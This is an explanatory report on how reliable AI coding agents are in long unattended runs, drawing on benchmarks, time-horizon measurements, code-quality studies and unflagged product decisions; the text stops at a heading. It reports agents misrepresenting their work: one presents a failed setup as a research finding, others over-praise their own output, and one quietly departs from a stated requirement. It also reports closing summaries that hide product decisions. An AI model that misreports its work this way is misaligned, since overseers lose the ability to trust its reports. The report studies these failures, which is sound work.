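# Reliability of AI coding agents in long autonomous runs

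## What does a coding agent do during a long unattended run?

A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes and runs code through tools, choosing each step based on the results of the last. A language model is a program that has learned to generate text and code from huge amounts of both. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples of coding agents. Earlier coding assistants, from 2021 on, suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed, whereas an agent takes on a whole task. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) treats this autonomy as the key characteristic of agents. It reports that 15 to 20% of projects on GitHub, the most common site for sharing code, had adopted agents to some extent in 2025. The share has more than doubled since late that year, according to Anthropic's *Agentic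 coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

In a long autonomous run, an agent works for about an hour to several days with little or no human input. Someone might type a request in the evening and find software in the morning that is finished or only appears to be. By then the agent has made many choices that nobody watched.

### The vocabulary of software work

Suppose a small online bookshop wants to let customers cancel orders. The *specification* is everything people have told the agent about what the software should do, both in the request and in any standing notes in the project's files. It can be a single sentence.

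A *test* is a small program that runs part of the software and checks the result against the expected one. For the bookshop, a test might place an order for €20, cancel it, and check that the customer gets €20 back. A computer can run thousands of tests in the time a person needs to try one by hand.

A *commit* is a saved version of the code with a short note on what changed. Programmers keep their commits in a version-control system, usually Git, and can go back to any of them when a later change breaks something. A *pull request* is a proposal to change the main version of the code. It has a description at the top and shows the added and deleted lines. In *code review*, someone, normally a colleague, reads the pull request and approves it or sends it back with comments. *Merging* adds the approved changes to the main version.

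### The loop

A language model can only produce text, so it relies on the software around it, called the *harness*, to open files and run commands. The harness gives the model tools, stores its notes and decides when it continues or stops. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is OpenAI's own account of how its harness does this.

The harness first assembles the prompt, a single long text that contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, the permissions, the project's notes and, at the end, the user's request. If the model replies with a tool call, such as a command to run, the harness executes it, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model replies with a message to the user instead.

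In the bookshop, a run might go as follows.

1. The agent reads the request and searches the code for everything that touches orders.
2. It opens the files that deal with payment and delivery, and writes a short plan.
3. It edits several files and adds a test for cancellation.
4. It runs all the tests. Two old ones fail, because some forgotten part of the program assumes that every order ends in a delivery.
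5. The error messages go into the prompt, the agent edits again, and the tests run again, as often as it takes.
6. It writes a closing summary: "Added order cancellation with refunds. All tests pass."

Robbes and colleagues describe the agent's loop as running until the model determines that the task is complete. Nothing in this basic design compares the closing summary with the work, unless a developer builds that check into the harness.

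Most runs between human prompts are short. Anthropic analysed some 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which each human prompt led to about ten actions on average, though sometimes to over 100.

### Keeping a run going for hours

The first obstacle to a longer run is memory. Codex resends the whole conversation with each call to the model, so every file the agent opens and every error it hits makes the prompt longer. Each model has a *context window*, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, and a run with hundreds of tool calls can fill it.

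The usual remedy is to summarise the history, which engineers call compaction. Bolin explains that when the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a much shorter version so the run can continue. The risk is that the shorter version omits a requirement, which is then no longer in the model's context. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came with an experimental alternative. According to InfoQ (2026), the agent keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and it can search earlier windows for requirements and test results.

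A more drastic method is to discard the history. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), an Anthropic engineer describes clearing the context window and starting a fresh agent with a written handover from the previous one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed this because it tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit. The next model, Opus 4.5, mostly did not do this, and the engineer dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns more generally that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. Findings about a particular harness also become outdated quickly for this reason.

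The simplest way to stretch a run over days is to restart the agent each time it stops. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that you can build this in an evening with a short script and a task file, and that commercial products mostly add failure recovery, security and monitoring. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Carlini describes doing roughly this at Anthropic, with sixteen agents working at once to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can execute. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build a working version of the Linux operating system's core, at a cost of just under $20,000.

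Each of those sessions began with no memory of the others, so the agents used files to pass information between them. They kept progress notes and lists of failed approaches, and they saved their work as Git commits. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file with the task's name. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second to choose another.

Carlini kept redesigning the agents' working environment throughout the project, though no human steered them step by step. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, all sixteen kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes until Carlini built a new test setup that let them work on different files. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks.

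Another way to use several agents is to give them different jobs. In the harness Anthropic describes, a planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running application looking for faults. The evaluator exists because agents tend to praise their own work confidently, even when it is plainly mediocre. One run began with a one-line request for a browser-based music production program, took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator found faults including a record button that switched on and off without recording anything.

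### What a person gets to see

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. This lets the user follow everything, but the run halts whenever they leave the desk, so long runs need the approvals switched off. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn lasts from a person's message until the agent stops. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring. That seems fair for someone sitting at a screen, but we can infer little from it about a run that continues overnight.

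With approvals off, a question from the agent may be the only thing a person sees before the run ends. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, the model can ask a question in Codex and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If no answer comes, OpenAI writes, it proceeds on reasonable assumptions where appropriate and waits when a decision has major consequences. The model itself has to judge which decisions are major.

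The agent ends the run by writing a summary, often together with a pull request. It typically writes the pull request's description too, so a reviewer's first account of the run comes from the agent that did the work. There are usually logs, but they get long. Carlini's agents generated 140 million tokens (pieces of words) in two weeks, more than a person could read in a working year.

Some teams no longer require a human to look at pull requests. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Over five months, the team, which began with three engineers, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and the code grew to about a million lines. Humans could review a change but didn't have to. Other agents did nearly all the reviewing, and the agent that wrote a change often merged it. The engineers set priorities, turned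 user feedback into acceptance criteria and checked outcomes. For complex work, the agents kept plans with a log of decisions alongside the code. Lopopolo cautions that this approach depended heavily on the team's tooling and shouldn't be expected to carry over to other projects without similar investment.

Several products now start runs without a person, either on a schedule or in response to an event such as a new bug report. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, compared five deployed coding agents and found no public documentation that any of them weighs the benefit of interrupting a developer against the disruption.

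### Product decisions and implementation details

The bookshop's request left many questions open. Some were *product decisions*, which change what users get or what the software promises, such as whether a customer can still cancel once the parcel has left the warehouse. Others were *implementation details*, which concern how the code works inside and which no customer would notice, such as whether to mark a cancelled order in the existing list of orders or move it to a separate list.

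The agent has to settle both to finish the job. If it lets customers cancel after dispatch and doesn't mention it, it has made an *unflagged decision*, which is a product decision that the specification doesn't cover and the agent doesn't report. The closing summary in the example, "Added order cancellation with refunds. All tests pass", would be true under either rule, so the shop's owner couldn't learn from it which one the agent chose.

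The owner may well have settled the question months ago in a chat with the warehouse, but the agent can't see that chat. As Lopopolo puts it, whatever an agent can't reach while it runs effectively doesn't exist for it, including chat threads and anything people only remember.

Anthropic had a model sort the decisions in Claude Code sessions into planning decisions (the goal, the general approach and when the work is finished) and execution decisions (such as which commands to run and which files to edit). People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This division is close to the one between product decisions and implementation details, though the choice of an approach can be purely internal. The bigger problem is that the study covers only interactive sessions, typically with about four turns, in which the person can respond repeatedly. It leaves out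 non-interactive use, which probably includes many of the long unattended runs.

When a person gives only one instruction, the agent has to do more of the planning. In another of Anthropic's harness runs, a planning agent turned a one-sentence request for a tool to make retro video games into a specification with sixteen features, including music, an AI level designer and links for sharing finished games, none of which were in the request. The engineer had told the planning agent to be ambitious and to look for places to add AI, so additions were expected, but the agent decided which features users would get.

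### How long real runs last, and how much code they produce

The median turn in Claude Code, meaning one stretch of agent work, lasted about 45 seconds in data Anthropic published in February 2026. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly, so fewer than one turn in a thousand lasted an hour or more. These figures measure how long the agent worked, whereas an agent's *time horizon* measures how long a task would take a human expert.

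Developers report much longer runs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5-Codex model to automate time-consuming coding tasks* (2025) reports that OpenAI saw the model work alone for more than seven hours during testing. Lopopolo's team regularly had single runs of six hours or more, often while the engineers slept. Anthropic's product text for a model it released in June 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 / Fable 5*, states that the model can work for days at a time inside a harness. The developers describe what their best set-ups can do, while the percentiles describe everyday interactive use and predate the models of mid-2026. Long runs have probably become more common since, though it is hard to say by how much.

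The volume of code is easier to track, at least at companies that publish figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. By September, Claude was writing over 90% of contributions, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, which cites Anthropic's stock-market filing. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code and engineers approved it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

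Estimates of how much code AI writes depend on which code is counted. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive said that AI was already writing 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the share of merged lines was closer to 50%, and that the figure could approach 90% only if it included code such as single-use scripts.

Output per person has grown even faster. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to the filing, the third-quarter figure was more than 45 times the 2024 average, though the two figures may not count the same thing. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. But an engineer who wanted to check every line would still have many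 times more to read than two years earlier.

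## Do agents stay reliable as tasks get longer?

Coding agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. The best-known measure of this is the *time horizon* from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert two hours.

The two hours describe how hard the task is, though people often misread them as the time an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in half an hour. An agent can also be slower, running all night on a task that a programmer would finish in a morning.

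### From human times to a curve

METR starts by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and timing them on the tasks. It gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts at each. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few usable times and used an expert's estimate instead.

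Each agent then gets six runs at every task, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. (People review the runs that look like cheating and correct the scores.) METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped line that starts near 100% for very short tasks and sinks towards zero for very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

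t(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

When b is small, the slope is gentle, so the agent sometimes succeeds at tasks much longer than its 50% horizon and sometimes fails at much shorter ones.

For example, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR estimated its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes. For p = 0.8, (1/p − 1) is 0.25. The ratio of the two horizons is 70/720, or about 0.097, so 0.25^(1/b) must be about 0.097, and b is roughly 0.59.

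We can use these two numbers to estimate success rates for tasks of other lengths. If the bookshop's order cancellation would take a freelance programmer four hours, the curve gives Opus 4.6 a 66% chance of success. About one attempt in three would fail, even though the task is only a third as long as the agent's headline horizon.

### Does the risk grow with every hour?

A natural explanation for the falling success rate is that a longer task has more steps, and each step is another chance to make a fatal mistake. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, turned this idea into a *constant-hazard model*. It assumes that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task's human length. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

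p(t) = 2^(−t/h), and so t(p) = h × log2(1/p)

For p = 0.8, the logarithm is about 0.32, so any agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon. The table extends both formulas to higher success rates.

| Success rate | Task length on the fitted curve | Task length under constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
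| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 10 minutes |

METR doesn't publish horizons above 80% because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The last three rows are therefore extrapolated, and the twenty-second figure is only a rough estimate. But the two columns already differ widely at 80%, where METR does have data. The difference reverses on long tasks. For a 24-hour task, constant hazard predicts 25% success, while the fitted curve predicts 40%.

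The most likely reason is that tasks differ in more than length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes its 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its success rate was far from 50% on most of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that tasks fall into two equal groups and an agent has a constant hazard rate within each, with a half-life of 100 hours in one and one hour in the other. Pooling the tasks gives a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is then 0.15, compared with 0.32 if the hazard rate were constant across all tasks. So Ord's model could be right about each kind of task and still not fit METR's data as a whole.

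This matters to anyone deciding whether to let an agent run unsupervised. If risk built up steadily during a run, the obvious remedy would be to split the job into short pieces and check each one. But if agents fail mostly on certain kinds of task, they will still fail on short pieces of that kind, and knowing where a particular agent is weak is more useful.

### How firm the numbers are

The fitted curve is based on the assumption that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the time a human needs for it doubles. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from the data instead, they found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore made a much smaller advance than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This is another reason to distrust the lower rows of the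 table.

METR's test suite had too few long tasks to measure agents reliably at that length. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had only 19 tasks with an estimated length above eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

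The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included that uncertainty throughout the calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. The growth rate was much less sensitive, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every variation. These variations don't cover the possibility that METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data.

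The trend is more trustworthy than any single time horizon, but both are based on clean, well-specified tasks whose results a program can score. METR suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, since someone who already knows the project would usually need less time. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks.

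### METR's update of November 2026

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it based this on only six data points. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, argued that METR's January 2026 revision of the task suite confirmed the speed-up. The revision doesn't seem to have created the speed-up by shifting the scores, because the new estimates for 14 models in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) mostly fell within the old confidence intervals.

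But the suite was running out of hard tasks. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the original ones took people eight hours or less. On 20 November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, which again means tenfold growth in a year.

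Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

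The article attributes the gap partly to training. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training process rewards the successful ones. A computer can check a program or a calculation in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and people may never agree.

A programming job usually includes some work that tests can check and some that they can't. In the bookshop project, the agent can run a test to see whether a refund equals the price paid. No test in the project shows whether customers will find the cancellation page confusing, and the owner may not find out until weeks later.

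### Results on real work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested agents on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of recurring jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, on which Epoch graded agents by the standards it applies to employees. In October the top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. If a person had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

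The agents did better at coding and data analysis than at jobs that needed judgment, but one failure came in work close to programming. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The agent then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Nothing crashed, and someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed the finding.

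Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including the two that lead its index of general capability. None met the employee standard (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The tasks came from one small research organisation and many didn't involve software, so the pass rates don't carry over to coding. But the results show that even the models with the top benchmark scores still produce work that someone has to fix.

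OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on its own researchers' use of agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents completed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

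*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the OpenAI figures, and similar ones from Google, to argue against forecasts built on METR's trend. For the same models, the 80% horizons expected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also estimates that the best models of 1 September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's, so those estimates are about 12 and 9 minutes.

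The ratios probably make the benchmarks look worse than they are. METR didn't measure the long horizons in this comparison; Naam derived them from Epoch's index, which critics consider the wrong measure. Critics also object that some of the tasks researchers give agents may be impossible, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. Even so, only very large errors could explain a 33-fold gap, and twelve minutes is far shorter than an overnight run.

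OpenAI's numbers are also hard to reconcile with a constant risk of failure per minute. If an agent succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks, a constant risk would halve its success rate with every 37 minutes of task length, leaving it below 4% on a three-hour task. The reported rate for tasks of that length is 46%. The 80% and 46% figures may come from different models or months, but that can't fully explain such a large mismatch. In real work, agents seem to fail at a fair number of short requests for reasons that have little to do with length.

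### Projects that would take people months

Some of the most impressive results come from projects far longer than any task in METR's original suite. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser, wrote a C compiler, or ported a giant game to another platform, each of which would take a person working alone weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than most people expected and better than the agents' measured time horizons would suggest.

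One explanation is that a big project isn't always a long task in METR's sense. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A task is long when each step depends on the previous ones, as in debugging a complex system where every fix exposes another fault. Carlini's compiler was somewhere in between, since the agents could divide much of the work until they tried to compile the Linux kernel and all hit the same bug.

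All of Cotra's examples are also very well-specified. A C compiler has to follow a published language standard, and developers can test it on the enormous amount of existing C code. A copy of a game can be checked against the original. When an agent makes a mistake in such a project, an automatic check has a good chance of catching it within minutes, so mistakes don't have to pile up over days.

Few ordinary projects come with anything like this. The bookshop's owner has one sentence and an idea of how the shop should work. An agent that can build a compiler is certainly skilled enough to write the cancellation feature, but its success with the compiler is little evidence of whether the feature will be what the owner wanted.

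### What happens when agents keep extending their own code

Software in use keeps changing, and new features are usually built on existing code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents extend code they wrote themselves. It has 36 problems, each split into three to eight rounds, for a total of 196 rounds. In the first round, the agent writes a small program from scratch. In each later round, it gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the conversation in which it wrote that code.

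In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files. The second round adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that designs everything around Python in the first round has to rewrite a lot of code later. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, and the agent never sees the tests.

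None of the 15 models passed every test in every round of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests in 14.8% of rounds. That figure understates the agents' reliability because each round repeats the earlier tests, so one early mistake can make every later round fail. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of rounds when only tests of that round's new features were counted, and 66.8% when only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows were counted. The researchers had also excluded any problem that a leading agent could solve in one go.

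Across the models, the share of rounds in which the explicitly requested behaviour worked fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per round more than doubled. Some of the fall may come from later requests being harder.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the state of the code in two ways. *Structural erosion* tracks how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in a few overgrown functions. Each function's weight is the number of independent paths through it times the square root of its line count, and erosion is the share of total weight in functions with more than ten paths. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

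Agents tend to add new logic to an existing function when a separate one would be cleaner, and erosion measures this. In the bookshop, cancellation might become one more special case in a long function that already handles payment, delivery and gift vouchers. Cancellation works, but the next change to delivery is more likely to break it.

The agents' code became more eroded in 77% of their runs through a problem and more verbose in 75.5%. It was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. The human projects also got worse over time, but less often and by less.

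Instructions to write clean code reduced initial verbosity by up to about a third, but the code then got worse at the same rate as without them. The instructions also raised the cost per round by 12.1% on average and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points. Asking for clean code at the start of a long run therefore doesn't replace having a person or another agent clean it up later.

### What newer models have improved

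The clearest improvement is on well-specified tasks with automatic checks. METR finds very similar trends in its 50% and 80% horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed 50% and 80% of the time, so agents reach 80% reliability at a given task length some time after they reach 50%. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about ten times the 80% horizon. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold gain takes a year. If both trends hold, next year's agents will succeed 80% of the time on tasks that agents complete half the time today. By the same calculation, they would reach 95% on those tasks in about two years, though this estimate relies on the doubtful lower part of the curve.

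Code quality has improved across successive versions of one developer's models but not the other's. The table shows each version's erosion and verbosity scores on SlopCodeBench, averaged over all rounds (lower is better).

| Model | Rounds with all tests passing | Rounds with core tests passing | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
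| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 56.1% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |

OpenAI's later models wrote much cleaner code, while Anthropic's later models wrote slightly messier code even though they handled more of the core requests. So agents don't inevitably write messy code, and higher test scores don't guarantee cleaner code. These averages don't show whether GPT 5.5's code also decayed more slowly from round to round. All of these models are older than the ones developers were using by November 2026.

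Progress on judgment is harder to see. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warns that work whose correctness is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. Still, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and its staff now partly automate that task.

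METR also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects that trends on such hard-to-verify work will remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

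## Why do agents make product decisions without saying so?

Suppose the bookshop's owner types "add discount codes to the shop" in the evening and lets an agent work overnight. The agent can easily write the code, but the request leaves much of the feature undefined.

| Open question | Answers that fit the request | What the owner would probably learn from the closing summary |
|---|---|---|
| Can a customer combine codes? | One code per order, or a 10% code and a €5 code together | The rule, if the agent wrote one |
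| Does the discount apply before or after tax? | Either | Nothing |
| When does a code marked "30 November" expire? | At the start or end of that day, by the server's clock or the shop's | That codes can expire |
| What does a refund return? | The book's list price, or the customer's share of what they paid | Nothing |

The summary might read, "Added percentage and fixed-amount discount codes with expiry dates. All tests pass." The agent may also list a limit of one code per order if it built one, but if customers can combine codes only because nothing stops them, the agent has no work to list.

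The refund is the worst case. A customer buys two €20 books with a €10 discount code, pays €30 and sends one book back. If the agent leaves the shop's old refund code unchanged, it has made a product decision, and the shop may pay back €20 for a book that cost the customer €15.

The expiry date is easy to get wrong too. Many servers run on UTC, which is an hour behind Paris in winter. If a program treats "30 November" as midnight at the start of that day, the code would expire at 1 a.m. in Paris, almost a day before customers expect.

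Even tiny programs contain choices that the request leaves open. In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) counted 676 *implicit assumptions* in code that language models wrote for 180 vague requests, with two to five per request. An implicit assumption is a choice that the code depends on but the request doesn't state, where another choice would also fit the request but make the program behave differently. One login system of under a dozen lines contained five, including a weak method of storing passwords. Wu's count includes implementation details such as the choice of algorithm, so the number of product decisions is lower.

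### Every request has gaps

This cause has the best support, partly because it follows from what a specification is. Mitsui (2026) points out in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* that a requirement that settled every question would be the program itself. Even a request to compute a sphere's volume from its radius leaves open what to do with a negative radius.

People also leave things out on purpose. *TestJack* (2026), which examines how far we can trust coding benchmarks, reports that people who write tasks routinely omit what they expect any reader to infer. This is harmless when writer and reader share a background. For example, the bookshop's owner would never think to write that a customer shouldn't get back more than they paid.

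In traditional software projects, people turn requirements into a design and the design into code, and someone may notice an ambiguity at each step. Wu argues that a model combines these steps and resolves the ambiguities silently. An agent on a long run may still write a plan first, but nobody reads it at night. Nor could the owner have settled everything in advance, because, as *Ambig-SWE* (2025) notes, real tasks often have several connected gaps that emerge only during the work.

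Sometimes the existing software contains the answer to a product question, but the agent misses it. In the case study *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent moved an old system to new technology. It kept the rules written as explicit checks but missed rules hidden in optional parameters and settings, including one that stopped users from deleting certain codes. The study covers only one system, but most old software has such rules.

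### Models tend to settle on one reading

A model can misinterpret an ambiguous request the same way on every attempt. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave three models the same short programming tasks many times and compared how the resulting programs behaved. Often every program followed the same wrong interpretation.

One task asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. Such repeated misreadings affected 3% of tasks in one standard benchmark, over 10% in a second and 32% in a third. The rate rose above 50% on deliberately vague versions of the second benchmark.

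Models probably fall back on patterns that are common in the code they learned from. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because it measured how often the models repeated a reading, not where the reading came from. It also tested older models on short functions. And models don't always repeat themselves. Mitsui cites another study in which two programs from the same model differed on 28% of inputs when the request was ambiguous, compared with 57% for programs from different models.

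The common pattern is often what the owner wants. When it isn't, running the agent again may well produce the same choice, so a second run is a poor way to find hidden decisions. The tests may not reveal them either. Mitsui had three models write 600 sets of tests for requirements with a known gap, and 42.7% of the sets had no test that could distinguish the two readings.

### Training may reward finishing

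Developers train models partly by rewarding code that passes tests. *TestJack* suggests that an agent may recognise an unstated requirement and still skip it, because it gets no credit for behaviour that no test checks. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that rewarding completion favours agents that act over those that hold back. Harness instructions also often call for minimal changes.

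This is plausible, but both are explanations of behaviour that researchers observed in finished models. To test them properly, someone would have to train models that differ only in whether they get credit for raising open questions.

We have firmer evidence that instructions matter. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting with it, waiting to answer questions, or that the user was very busy. Over the same 300 trials, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) found that the instructions harnesses add to a request remain largely hidden from users. The bookshop's owner therefore can't easily know whether the product includes an instruction to work without asking.

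### Early choices can drop out of context

An agent might choose a time zone six hours before it writes its summary, and by then compaction may have removed the choice from its context. The code still uses that time zone, but Mitsui notes that nothing in the code marks where the model made a choice. Even when an agent writes plans, decisions can become hard to find across successive revisions, a problem that *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) tries to solve with separate decision records.

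There is little evidence that compaction causes this, and it is unclear how often compaction removes a product decision. It also can't be the main cause, because Wu found unreported choices in programs so short that the model lost no context.

### Agents report work, not rejected alternatives

*Making Software Meaningful* (2026) observes that most of the record of an unattended run comes from the agent itself. Even a long record can omit the alternatives the agent turned down.

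*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies cases in which an agent considers a choice that meets a stated requirement, then settles for one that doesn't. In one task, a function had to repair the failed parts of a record while preserving the correct ones. The agent first planned to do this, then switched to a method that could overwrite correct parts. It noted in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code failed two of 69 tests.

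To bring out such choices, Wang and Zhang interrupted agents just before they wrote code. Posing as the people who maintained the task description, the researchers asked each agent where it had concluded that it could handle a requirement differently. GPT-5.6-Luna reported at least one such case in 61 of 113 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did in 105. These counts include cases where the agent hadn't yet decided, and language models did most of the labelling.

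Wang and Zhang's explanation is that an agent working as a developer has already accepted its choice, so it sees no mistake to report. An agent advising the maintainers has a reason to mention the choice, because they may want to rewrite the requirement. GPT-5.6-Luna solved 49.6% of the tasks when the researchers asked it to give this advice and then recheck its choices. It solved 43.4% when they asked the same question without the advisor role, no more than when they asked nothing. The difference is only seven tasks, and they ran each version only once, so the explanation needs more testing.

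These agents departed from written requirements, so they are unlikely to be more forthcoming about product decisions that the requirements didn't cover.

### How often agents speak up in real sessions

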